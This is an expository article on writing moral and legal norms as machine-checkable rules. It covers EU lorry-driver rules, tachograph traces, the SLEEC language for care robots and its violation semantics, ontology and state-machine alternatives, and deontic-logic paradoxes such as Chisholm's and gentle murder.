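# Moral rules in a formal language with automatic violation detection: what can be expressed and where loopholes arise

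## Moral rules, rule languages and the programs that check them

Some standards of conduct are exact enough to write in a small formal language so that a computer can find violations. With speed limits, for example, a sensor records a car's speed, a program compares it with the limit, and a ticket follows if the car was speeding. Engineers and lawyers have tried the same approach with lorry drivers' rest breaks, tax law, robots that look after people at home, and AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions to reach a goal.

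A *norm* is a standard of conduct that people hold. It may be moral (keep your promises), legal (pay your taxes) or social (do not read over a stranger's shoulder). A *rule* is a norm, or part of one, written in the formal language, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the differences between norms and the rules meant to express them.

Norms come in three basic kinds. An obligation requires an act, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission allows one. Regulation (EC) No 561/2006, the European Union's law on the hours of lorry and coach drivers, contains all three. A driver must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, must not normally drive for more than nine hours in a day, and may extend the nine hours to ten twice a week. The traditional scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* has two further statuses, the omissible (what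 one may leave undone) and the optional (what one may do or leave undone).

A norm's wording can also fail to match its purpose. *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, a study of how lay people judge culpability, equates the letter of a law with its literal meaning, which draws a sharp line between legal and illegal acts. In one of its examples, anyone who parks in a space for disabled drivers without a permit breaks the law, whatever their state of health. A driver who can barely walk but has no permit therefore breaks the letter of the law while using the space for its intended purpose. According to its preamble, reproduced in the legal database vLex, the drivers' regulation is meant to improve working conditions and road safety. A program that checks compliance with the regulation tests only the letter, unless somebody turns the purpose into further rules.

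### Why a special language

A *domain-specific language*, or DSL, is a small formal language for one kind of task. Spreadsheet formulas are an everyday example. The DSLs discussed here are for stating rules of conduct, which could also be written in ordinary prose or in a general programming language such as Java.

Everyone affected by a law written in prose can read it, and a judge or an official can apply it with common sense. But a program cannot run on prose, so a programmer has to settle every ambiguity first, usually without legal training and without telling anyone. A law written in a formal language means exactly one thing, and mathematicians can prove that a program conforms to it, but most citizens cannot read it, which is a problem for a law. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) compares the advantages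 and disadvantages of the two approaches and recommends neither.

A general programming language could express almost any rule. But the more a language can express, the harder it is for a computer to analyze rules written in it, and past a certain point no general method can answer some questions about them. A small language can express less, but it lets a tool search a whole set of rules for contradictions, and a nurse or a lawyer may be able to follow the result.

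The limit on daily driving shows how compact a formal version can be. Guintchev and colleagues wrote it in Gallina, the language of a proof-checking program called Rocq. Their definition takes the list of a driver's daily driving times in one week, *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ, in hours, and returns "true" exactly when

- every *d*ᵢ is at most 10, and
- no more than two of the *d*ᵢ are greater than 9.

It takes up two lines of code, which rely on separate definitions of a duration and of a week's driving. A reader needs some training to follow those lines.

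Rule languages for robots stay closer to English. In the one that Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe, a rule names a trigger, a response and, if the author wishes, a time limit. (The initials of the five adjectives give the language its name, SLEEC.) In that style, the duty to take a break might come out like this:

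```
when DrivingLimitReached then BreakStarted within 1 minute
when BreakStarted then not DrivingStarted within 45 minutes
```

The capitalised names stand for *events*, things that happen at a moment and that the system can register, such as a smoke alarm going off. The "1 minute" doesn't come from the regulation. The rule's author has to invent a deadline, because without one a driver could postpone the break forever and never violate the rule.

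The second line also contains a mistake. A driver who stops for ten minutes' coffee after the first hour and then drives on would violate it, although the regulation requires no break at that point. The repair needs a *measure*, a value that the system can read whenever it needs it, such as whether a break is due:

```
when BreakStarted and breakDue then not DrivingStarted within 45 minutes
```

The two rules still omit the driver's right to split the break in two and the exception for a driver who begins a longer rest instead, even though this piece of law is short and unusually clear.

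### From a principle to a verdict

Hardly anyone disputes the norm behind the regulation, that people should not drive when they are tired. Several people must work on it before a program can report that somebody has broken it, and each of them can introduce an error.

The principle is safety, which fatigue endangers. The tachograph, the recording device in the cab, does not measure fatigue, so the legislators used time at the wheel without a break as a *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for what matters. The proxy is sensible but plainly imperfect, since a driver who lay awake all night may be dangerous after twenty minutes. Designers of care robots also use a proxy when they let a user's spoken assent stand for the user's autonomy.

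Time at the wheel needs a proxy of its own. Joosten and Montoya García (2024) point out in *Le Nozze di Giustizia* that an instrument cannot observe "driving". Neither speed nor a running engine can define it, because a driver stopped at a red light is still driving, and a driver asleep in the cab may have the engine on for the air conditioning. The tachograph measures motion, and the regulation never properly defines driving.

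Next, someone turns the wording into a formal rule, and people who do this independently produce different rules. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act in a logic of duties and exceptions. Working alone, they agreed exactly on at most 10% of the terms and on none of the rules. Counting terms and rules that differed in form but matched in meaning, they agreed on about half of the terms and 3% of the rules. Some of these differences are only stylistic, since two rules can look different and still decide every case the same way. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, avoided this problem by comparing decisions. Language models produced nine encodings of each of ten EU provisions, and a solver searched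 for cases on which two encodings disagreed. How similar two encodings looked did not predict how often they disagreed, and some of the disagreements matched real controversies in the legal commentaries. The models were given only the text of the articles, without the case law a lawyer would consult, so the experiment probably overstates how much careful experts would disagree.

There is no complete set of authoritative answers to check encoded legal rules against, because only a court can give the authoritative reading of a provision, and courts rule only on what people bring before them. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), earlier projects mostly checked their encodings against calculators, experts' answers or the administration's own code, which may misread the law in the same way.

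The rule applies to a *trace*, the time-stamped record of events and measures. A trace can be wrong because a sensor failed, but it can also mislead when every sensor works. Tachographs record by the second, while the driving rules count in minutes, so under a further regulation each minute is labelled, roughly, by the longest unbroken activity within it. The result depends on when the minute begins. Official time includes leap seconds, which tachograph clocks ignored, so the two were 27 seconds apart when Joosten and Montoya García wrote. They describe a five-hour pattern of stops and starts that counts entirely as rest by one clock and entirely as driving by the other. No real driver would produce that pattern, but in real records the choice of clock changed the recorded driving time by around 8%.

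A *monitor* is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports whether a rule has been violated. Inspectors use software to check stored tachograph files in the same way, but different products apply different readings of the law. Suppose that a driver starts on Sunday evening, finishes early on Monday and has driven for ten hours. The law allows two such long days a week but does not specify which week this one belongs to. According to *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* (Müller and Joosten, 2023), one product, Police Controller, lets its user choose the week or have the program pick whichever makes the fine smallest. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) describes a similar problem in an electronic vote count in New South Wales. The law was ambiguous, the official specification contradicted itself, and the certified software followed the defective reading,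 which changed the result of a council election.

The last step is the verdict, and people can disagree about it even when a rule has no vague words. Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and two colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed limits and the speed record of a car on an hour-long commute, and asked each to write a program that issued tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?* on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. The programmers had to decide whether ten consecutive readings over the limit made ten offences or one, a question that police officers with speed guns had never faced. They also had to decide whether to enforce the limit strictly or tolerate small excesses. When asked afterwards whether they would like to drive under their own programs, all said no except one, who said yes if she could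 have a secret exemption, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

Only the middle of this chain can be proved mathematically. One can prove what follows from a rule, and that a program applies the rule correctly to any trace. People must judge how well hours represent fatigue, how well motion represents hours, and whether the formula matches the legal text, and a proof does not make those judgements more reliable.

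### Two ways for a rule to be wrong

A mistake at any point makes the rule either permit conduct that the norm forbids or forbid conduct that the norm permits.

Joosten and Montoya García give an example of wrongful permission. Under the labelling regulation, a single minute of rest between two minutes of driving counts as driving, but two minutes of rest count as rest. If a driver drives for one minute, stands still for two, drives for one more, and repeats this 135 times, nine hours pass. The official driving time is 135 × 2 = 270 minutes, or four and a half hours, so the driver only has to take a break at the end. Joosten and Montoya García admit that the schedule is artificial, but a bad enough traffic jam would come close to it, and the tachograph cannot distinguish a jam from a rest.

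Wrongful prohibition is the more familiar problem. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, describes a driver who pulled into a junction at a red light to let an emergency vehicle through. A camera flashed, and a ticket came a week later. In the speeding experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even though the cruise control was set to exactly that speed. Designers of such systems often allow some tolerance. Red-light cameras commonly have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, according to a report quoted in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015).

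Calinescu and colleagues use *insufficiency* to mean that a whole set of rules still permits some undesirable behaviour that its writers listed in advance, and *over-restriction* (their word is "over-restrictiveness") to mean that the set forbids behaviour the system is needed for. Correcting one error tends to produce the other. The provision about single minutes of rest prevents a driver from claiming a pause at a junction as a break, but it also counts a minute as driving when the driver really did get out and stretch. The grace period protects drivers who were only unlucky, but it also lets a few offenders escape.

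People may go looking for a wrongful permission, unlike a wrongful prohibition, and it then becomes a loophole. According to the preamble to the 2006 regulation, it had "proved possible" under the previous regulation to schedule breaks so that a driver went too long without a full one. The legislators responded by requiring the first part of a split break to last at least 15 minutes and the second at least 30.

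### Who has tried it

According to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020), attempts to put parts of the law into logical form go back at least to 1914, but a century of work has produced no systematic method. In 1926 the philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari (2026) explain in *Mally's Deontic Logic* that the system implies that a thing is obligatory if and only if it is the case, which almost all later logicians have rejected. Much later, governments took up "rules as code", the idea that the state should publish an official machine-readable version of a law so that each software firm need not interpret the prose itself. New South Wales did so with its Community Gaming Regulation 2020, which *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) describes. Robotics engineers adopted machine-readable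 rules for machines that share a home or a hospital ward with people, and developed the SLEEC language with people from outside engineering. Builders of AI agents now use such rules as guardrails, checks that run alongside the agent and block or require particular actions.

Plato argued in the *Statesman* that no simple law can be best for everyone at all times, because people and their actions differ and human affairs keep changing. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that nobody can produce a set of rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Both were surely right, but a rule set for a lorry or a care robot does not have to cover every conceivable circumstance, so the useful questions are narrower. Which norms can people encode well enough to rely on a checker's verdicts? Which norms are hard to encode, and is the obstacle the language, the sensors or the norm itself? How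 do people and machines exploit differences between a rule and its purpose?

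## The parts of a formal rule, and what counts as breaking it

People can rely on a checker's verdicts only if they know exactly what its rules mean. The SLEEC language is small enough to describe almost in full. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) give the most complete account of it in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. They developed the syntax with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred it to the "if … then … else" of ordinary programming, mainly because it makes rules with several exceptions easier to read.

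A SLEEC specification has two blocks. The first lists every event, measure and constant that the rules can use, and the second contains the rules.

### What the rules can mention

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the language with a robot from a project called ALMI. It has a mobile base and an arm, and it supports a person at home who has mild cognitive and physical impairments. The project team chose its tasks together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The robot helps with cooking a simple pasta dish, and it calls emergency support if it finds the person lying on the floor or if there is a fire. In SLEEC syntax, the definitions for its first rules would look like this:

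```
def_start
  event MealTime
  event InformUser
  event RemindLater
  event SmokeDetectorAlarm
  event HumanOnFloor
  event CallEmergencySupport
  measure userOccupied: boolean
  measure humanAssents: boolean
def_end
```

Some of these events happen to the robot, like the smoke alarm, and others are its own acts, like the call. The syntax does not distinguish between them, so rule writers must use their own judgment to avoid writing a rule that requires the smoke alarm to go off.

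A measure can be a yes-or-no value ("boolean"), a number, or a step on an ordered scale. Getir Yaman and colleagues use a firefighting drone as their running example, with measures for whether a person is nearby, the air temperature, and whether the wind is light, moderate or strong. The example also has a constant, the time allowed for sounding an alarm, which need not be set until the drone goes into service.

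The language assumes that every measure has a value immediately available. This is realistic for a temperature reading. A user's distress is much harder to establish because software has to infer it from signs such as heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. A rule that mentions distress still treats the inferred value as fact.

### Three rules for a care robot

Calinescu and colleagues give the robot three rules, R1 to R3. The first is about meals:

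```
R1 when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
   unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

At meal time, the robot must tell the user within ten minutes. If the user is busy with something the robot should not interrupt, it must postpone the reminder instead.

R2 deals with fire:

```
R2 when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
```

When the smoke detector goes off, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes.

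R3 deals with falls, and it starts with a similar duty:

```
R3 when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

When the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes. An exception for people who do not want the call completes the rule:

```
   unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

If the person does not assent, the robot must not make the call for four minutes. (The rule as printed has four minutes for this ban, although the accompanying text speaks of three.)

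As in the driving rules, the trigger follows "when" and the response follows "then". A trigger can also have a *guard*, which is a condition on the measures, added with "and". "Unless" introduces an exception, which may have its own response.

A ban must have a time limit, because otherwise a single trigger would forbid the act forever. In R3, if the person does not assent, the ban ends after four minutes and the rule then requires nothing, so a robot that never calls for help complies with it. R3 can also forbid the call that R2 requires if the smoke alarm goes off after a fall.

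The remaining construct, "otherwise", does not appear in these three rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues use it for the drone:

```
when CameraStart and personNearby
then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
otherwise GoHome
```

The drone has two seconds to warn a bystander that it is filming. If it fails to, perhaps because the loudspeaker is broken, it has to fly home. "Otherwise" adds this kind of fallback obligation, which applies once the drone has missed its deadline, whereas "unless" changes what the rule requires because of the circumstances. Rule writers can attach "otherwise" only to a required act. To require an apology after a forbidden act, for example, they have to write a separate rule triggered by that act.

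### When a trace fulfils or violates a rule

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define the meaning of the rules over traces. A trace is a finite sequence of states, each of which is a triple:

(*E*₁, *M*₁, *t*₁), (*E*₂, *M*₂, *t*₂), …, (*E*ₙ, *M*ₙ, *t*ₙ)

Here *E*ᵢ is the set of events that happen at state *i*, and it may be empty. *M*ᵢ gives the value of every measure at that state, and *t*ᵢ is the time, which increases from each state to the next.

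The definitions below assume that a rule's trigger occurs at state *i* and that *d* is the time limit. If *d* is a formula that contains measures, their values at state *i* determine it.

- *Positive obligation*, "*e* within *d*". The trace fulfils it if *e* occurs at some state *j*, no earlier than *i*, with *t*ⱼ ≤ *t*ᵢ + *d*. The trace violates it at state *j* if *t*ⱼ = *t*ᵢ + *d* and *e* has not occurred at any state from *i* to *j*.
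- *Negative obligation*, "not *e* within *d*". The trace fulfils it if *e* occurs at no state between the times *t*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ + *d*, both included. The trace violates it at the first state in that period at which *e* occurs.
- *Conditional obligation*, "if *p*, then *O*", where *O* is one of the two obligations above. The trace fulfils it if *p* is false at state *i* or if the trace fulfils *O*. The trace violates it at state *j* if *p* is true at state *i* and the trace violates *O* at *j*.
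- *Chain*, "*A* otherwise *B*". The trace fulfils it by fulfilling *A*, or by violating *A* at some state *j* and then fulfilling *B*, with *B*'s time limit counted from *j*. The trace violates the chain when it has violated *A* and then violates *B* as well, and the violation falls at the moment when *B* fails.

(For negative obligations, one printed clause contradicts the clause before it. "The first state at which *e* occurs" is evidently what Feng and colleagues mean.)

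A trace fulfils a rule if it fulfils the response every time the trigger occurs while the guard is true. If the trigger never occurs, the trace fulfils the rule automatically. A trace fulfils a rule set if it fulfils every rule in the set.

Under these definitions, a robot breaks a ban when it commits the forbidden act, but it breaks a duty to act only when the deadline arrives, even if the outcome was obvious earlier. If a care robot's only means of calling for help fails ten seconds after the smoke alarm, the robot does not break R2 until 110 seconds later.

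### The smoke alarm, minute by minute

R2 has no guard and no exceptions, so only the events and times matter. The table shows two traces, with times in seconds.

| Time | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no event | no event |
| 10 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | SmokeDetectorAlarm |
| 95 | CallEmergencySupport | no event |
| 130 | no event | no event |
| 150 | no event | CallEmergencySupport |

In both traces the trigger occurs at time 10. The limit is two minutes, so the deadline is 10 + 120 = 130. In trace A the robot calls at time 95, between 10 and 130, so the trace fulfils R2. In trace B the robot has not called by the deadline, so the trace violates R2 at time 130. The call at time 150 may still save the user's life, but it does not undo the violation.

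A call at exactly 130 would have been in time, because the period includes its endpoint. If the detector had gone off again at time 60, the single call at 95 would have satisfied R2 for both alarms, since R2 requires only that some call follow each alarm within two minutes. The call would also have satisfied R2 if the robot had made it for a reason other than the fire, such as finding the user on the floor.

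Detecting a violation also depends on which states the system records. If it stores a state only when something happens, trace B has no entry for time 130. The trace still fails to fulfil R2, because no call falls within the two minutes, but the violation has no state at which to occur, since the definition requires one timed exactly at the deadline. This is usually a minor problem for R2, but it is more serious for a rule with "otherwise". The time for the fallback runs from the state at which the first violation occurs, so without that state the fallback never comes into force. The recorder therefore has to add an entry at every deadline, even when nothing happens.

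A trace that stops too early causes a different problem. If the trace ends at time 60, it contains no call and so does not fulfil R2 under the definition above, even though the robot still has 70 seconds to make one. Feng and colleagues therefore add a second version of the definitions for unfinished traces, under which a trace passes if no violation has occurred yet.

### Rewriting "unless" as a condition

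None of the four definitions mentions "unless". Before applying them, Feng and colleagues' software rewrites each rule so that its exceptions become ordinary conditions. Their example concerns a robot that helps people dress:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
unless underDressed
```

The exception moves into the guard with a "not" in front of it:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
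then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

If the user asks for open curtains while underdressed, the guard is false and the rule does not apply, so the trace fulfils the rule whether the robot opens the curtains or leaves them closed. The exception removes the duty to open the curtains but does not forbid opening them, so a rule writer who wants to protect the user's privacy has to add a rule that forbids it in that case.

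When the exception has its own response, the rewriting produces two rules. R3 becomes:

```
when HumanOnFloor and humanAssents
then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

when HumanOnFloor and not humanAssents
then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

The rewritten form shows that the guard is part of the trigger, so only its value when the trigger occurs matters. If the user is dressed when asking for open curtains and starts to change clothes five minutes later, the robot still has to open the curtains within the half hour. In R3, *humanAssents* is evaluated when the robot detects the fall, before it has had a chance to ask. If the user says "yes, please call" a minute later, the ban still lasts another three minutes. A rule writer who wants the later answer to count could make it an event with its own rule.

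The rewritten R1 requires *InformUser* within ten minutes if the user is free, and *RemindLater* if the user is occupied. Neither half forbids the robot to interrupt, which is easy to miss in the original wording. A robot that postpones the reminder and then interrupts the user anyway therefore fulfils R1, although the exception is meant to prevent such interruptions.

When a rule has several exceptions in a row, the last one that applies prevails. Under another of the drone's rules, the drone must sound an alarm when it turns on its camera, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must go home. A second "unless" lifts these requirements if the temperature is above 35 °C, because there is probably a fire to film. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, analysed the language of such rules and translated them into classical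 logic. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that the common reading of "unless" as a plain "or" fails when exceptions are chained, so the translation needs care.

### One text, two definitions

Getir Yaman and colleagues define the same language differently, by translating each rule into tock-CSP, a notation for processes that run side by side. In tock-CSP, an event named "tock" marks the passing of each unit of time. They can then use an existing program, the model checker FDR, to compare rules with each other and with a model of the robot. But the two definitions can give different verdicts on the same behaviour.

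If a response has no "within", Feng and colleagues' definition gives it a time limit of zero, so it is due at once, whereas in tock-CSP it has no deadline. Suppose that the drone starts filming near a bystander at time 0, sounds no alarm, and flies home at time 5. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, it has violated its rule, because *GoHome* was due at time 2, when the alarm became overdue. In tock-CSP it has complied, and it would still be compliant if it had not left yet. Similarly, Feng and colleagues' definition makes *RemindLater* in R1 due the instant meal time arrives, while in tock-CSP the robot has no deadline for postponing the reminder.

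The definitions also differ on what a robot may do while a response is outstanding. Getir Yaman and colleagues describe two rules that both apply when a drone's battery is critical. With a person nearby and a temperature of 33 °C, one rule requires the drone to go home and the other to sound the alarm. Each rule also mentions the other's event in a different exception. In tock-CSP, a rule that is waiting for one of its events blocks the other events it mentions, so the drone can do neither, and FDR reports a conflict. Under the trace definition, the rules don't conflict, because a drone that does both at the same instant fulfils both rules.

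Each definition is reasonable, but the wording of a rule doesn't show which one a tool applies. A lawyer may find "then RemindLater" readable and still misjudge what it requires. The safest habit is to give every response an explicit time limit.

### What other languages can state

Events in SLEEC are only names, so *CallEmergencySupport* does not specify who called, about whom, or why. That is why a call about a fall satisfied the rule about smoke. Other families of languages can express these details, but each has its own gaps.

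*Temporal logic* extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Its metric versions, which add clock times, can express R2 in one line:

always (SmokeDetectorAlarm → eventually within 120 s CallEmergencySupport)

The basic version, linear temporal logic (LTL), deals only with the order of events, so it can require a call after the alarm but cannot directly limit the wait to two minutes. Temporal logic has an "until" operator, which SLEEC lacks. A designer might want the robot to stay with a fallen person until a carer arrives. Temporal logic can express this in a basic formula, but a SLEEC author has to guess a duration and forbid the robot to leave for, say, thirty minutes. Temporal logic can also state a permanent ban directly, but it has no built-in "unless" with a replacement duty, so the author has to rewrite such rules by hand.

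Getir Yaman and colleagues rejected temporal logic because they thought it would have helped them verify a robot against rules but not check the rules against each other. This seems too strong as a claim about the logic, since existing programs can test whether a set of temporal formulas is consistent. Their argument is more convincing as a reason to prefer one notation and one tool for both jobs.

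*Ontology languages* describe things and the relations between them. The best known is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, in which an author can define classes such as "vehicle" and relations such as "owner of". *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti, 2021) uses OWL for a traffic norm that requires whoever enters the restricted zone of Milan between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. to pay 6 euros within 24 hours. The formal version of the norm connects the entry to a vehicle, the vehicle to its owner, and the owner to a debt. A payment counts only if the amount is 6 euros, the recipient is Milan, and the reason is that particular entry. Somebody else may pay, but if nobody does, the owner has violated the norm. SLEEC could state the deadline, but it could not connect a payment to the right entry or the debt to the right person.

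OWL also supports inference from the meanings of acts. If an author records that playing an audio file is a way of using it, a ban on using the file also covers playing it. In SLEEC, *UseFile* and *PlayFile* would be unrelated names, and each would need its own rule.

OWL follows the "open-world assumption", under which a fact missing from the records is unknown rather than false. If the records contain no payment, one may still have been made, so OWL reasoning alone never concludes that the owner missed the deadline. Fornara and colleagues therefore add production rules, which are if–then instructions that change a stored set of facts. They turn each norm into three such rules. The first creates the debt when a vehicle enters, the second marks the debt as paid when a suitable payment arrives in time, and the third records a violation if the deadline passes before such a payment arrives.

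The same difficulty arises with SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language, which adds if–then rules to OWL. *Bridging Ethics and Law in AI Systems with a Structured Rule Language* (2025) gives a medical example in which a request for data is a violation if it concerns a patient and the values for consent and emergency are both "false". The rule does not fire unless somebody has entered "false" for consent, although a hospital would probably want to treat a missing consent form as a refusal. SWRL also has no "unless", so the rule writer must remember to add the emergency exception as a condition in every rule that needs it.

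*Abstract state machines* are closer to programs. Each state fully describes the objects in a small world, their properties and the relations between them. Each rule has the form "if condition then updates", and the updates change several values at once. These machines can therefore describe relations between persons, as OWL can, but they can also calculate and store information. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses them for a robot that guides diabetic patients through exercises in a rehabilitation centre. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement. If it has already encouraged the patient, it asks on its screen how the patient is feeling, and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends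 the session and alerts a nurse.

To follow this rule, the robot has to remember whether it has already encouraged the patient. An abstract state machine can store that as a value in its state, set it when the robot speaks and test it later. De Sanctis and colleagues write the rules in a variant of SLEEC and then translate them. Their variant adds "after", for an act that must wait, and "scope", which limits a rule to a setting such as training time or mealtime. Standard SLEEC has a word for "no later than" but none for "no earlier than", so rule writers have to express a delay as a short ban. An abstract state machine describes what happens next but has no built-in notion of a violation, so designers who want violations detected have to program the check themselves.

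SLEEC authors can get around most of these limits by hiding the difficult part in a measure. SLEEC cannot count, so it cannot express the limit of two long driving days a week that Guintchev and colleagues wrote in Gallina. But an author can declare a measure called *longDaysThisWeek* and leave the counting to other software, just as *breakDue* hid the arithmetic behind the driving rule's four and a half hours. An author could also declare *alreadyEncouraged* and *nobodyHasPaid* as measures. The rules stay short and readable, but part of the norm moves into ordinary program code, where the lawyers and nurses who approve the rules will not see it and the tools that check the rules against each other cannot examine it.

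## Obligation, permission and exception in formal logic

SLEEC has no symbol for "ought". Its definitions determine whether a trace fulfils a rule, but they provide no way to derive one duty from another. Most philosophers who study obligation have instead added a symbol for "ought" to ordinary logic so that they can derive duties from other duties. The resulting logic has flaws that would ruin a violation detector, and one of the repairs is the idea behind SLEEC's "otherwise".

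### Why "ought" is not a statement of fact

An agent can violate a norm without making anything inconsistent. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, takes this to be an important difference between norms and other constraints on a system. Suppose a programmer instead writes R2 as the plain fact that the robot calls emergency support within two minutes whenever the smoke alarm goes off. If the alarm goes off and the robot does nothing, R2 contradicts the record and must be false, even though a robot breaking a rule is no reason to delete it.

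Logicians often compare obligation with necessity. Whatever is necessary is true, and whatever is true is possible. If obligation worked the same way, people would do everything they ought to do, and everything they did would be permissible. Mally made roughly this mistake in his 1926 system, which equated the obligatory with the true.

Norms may not be true or false. When a traffic officer tells a driver "You may park here for one hour", the officer may be creating a permission. A passer-by who uses the same words is only reporting one, and on a common view only the report can be true or false. If norms are neither, they seem to have no logic, because logic studies how truth passes from premises to conclusions. Yet people draw conclusions from norms all the time. This conflict is called Jörgensen's dilemma. One widespread response, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is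 to apply logic only to reports of what a set of norms requires. This suits a violation detector, because its output is a report of this kind. For example, "According to R2, the robot had to call by time 130" is true or false whether or not one accepts R2.

### Standard deontic logic

The best-known logic of obligation, standard deontic logic, grew out of work that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. It adds one operator, O, to ordinary logic. O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*". With ¬ for "not", *p* is forbidden if O¬*p*, and *p* is permitted if ¬O¬*p*, that is, if it is not obligatory that not-*p*. Three principles govern the operator:

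- *K*: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If "if *p*, then *q*" is obligatory and *p* is obligatory, then *q* is obligatory.
- *D*: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- *Necessitation*: if logic alone proves *p*, then O*p*.

The rule of necessitation makes "it rains or it does not rain" obligatory. Most logicians accept this as a technical convenience, and few defend it as a truth about duty.

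The usual interpretation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some of these are acceptable from the standpoint of the actual world. O*p* is true if *p* holds in all the acceptable worlds, and *p* is permitted if it holds in at least one. D is then the assumption that at least one acceptable world exists.

The principles imply that if *p* logically implies *q*, then O*p* implies O*q*. This property is called inheritance. When *p* logically implies *q*, logic alone proves *p* → *q*, so necessitation gives O(*p* → *q*), and K then gives O*p* → O*q*. In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out an odd result. By inheritance, someone who has a duty to post a letter also has a duty to post it or burn it, and they can fulfil the second duty by burning it. A detector that gave credit for fulfilled duties would credit someone for burning the letter, although it would still report the failure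 to post it.

### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm described a man, Jones, whose neighbours need help:

1. Jones ought to go and help them.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells them so in advance.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

All four can be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. With *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming", the most literal translation is O*g*, O(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → O¬*t* and ¬*g*. The contradiction takes three steps:

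- K turns the second sentence into O*g* → O*t*, and the first sentence then gives O*t*.
- The third and fourth sentences give O¬*t*.
- D rules out having both.

One might hope to escape by writing the two conditional sentences in the same form, but then one of them becomes redundant.

| Sentences 2 and 3 in symbols | Logical fault | Effect on a detector |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) and ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Contradiction | Once Jones stays at home, every statement follows, including "Jones broke every rule" and "Jones broke no rule" |
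| O(*g* → *t*) and O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 | It demands that Jones, who is staying at home, say he is coming |
| *g* → O*t* and ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 | It demands that Jones go without telling anyone |

The literal translation fails when somebody breaks a rule, which is the case a detector is needed for. Dropping axiom D, which rules out conflicting obligations, does not help. O*t* and O¬*t* still give O(*t* ∧ ¬*t*). Since a contradiction implies everything, inheritance then makes everything obligatory. Every act is therefore also forbidden, and every trace contains violations.

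The last row of the table is the least harmful, but it still contains a demand that nobody made. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the same fault, known as the "pragmatic oddity", in a case about a promise. You promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you ought to apologise on Saturday if you don't help. If you then fail to help, it follows in the logic that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for breaking it.

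### Gentle murder

James Forrester's 1984 puzzle needs only one conditional. Doe must not kill his mother, but if he kills her, he must do it gently. He does kill her. Let *k* stand for "Doe kills his mother" and *s* for "Doe kills her gently". The premises are O¬*k*, *k* → O*s* and *k*.

- The second and third premises give O*s*.
- Killing someone gently is a way of killing them, so *s* logically implies *k*.
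- By inheritance, O*s* implies O*k*. Doe ought to kill his mother.

This contradicts the first premise. A detector that used this logic would record the killing both as a crime and as a duty fulfilled.

Rule sets for machines can easily contain the same pattern. For example, a care robot must not record the user in the bathroom, but if it does record, it must do so without sound. Recording without sound is still recording, so if the robot does record, the logic implies that it ought to record.

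Inheritance is the obvious source of the paradox, but giving it up would also lose useful conclusions. For example, inheritance extends a ban on using an audio file to playing it, since "not using" implies "not playing". Rule writers want a ban on a general act to cover its special cases, but inheritance also turns a duty to perform a special case into a duty to perform the general act, as in Doe's case. SLEEC avoids the paradox because its event names have no logical relations to one another.

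### Conditional obligation

One repair treats "if *p*, then *q* is obligatory" as a single unit, O(*q* | *p*), instead of building it from "if" and "ought". In Bengt Hansson's 1969 version, the formula is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds in which *p* holds. It can therefore be true both that Jones goes and tells his neighbours in the best worlds overall, and that he doesn't say he is coming in the best worlds in which he stays at home. Similarly, the best worlds overall contain no killing, and in the best worlds that do contain a killing, it is gentle.

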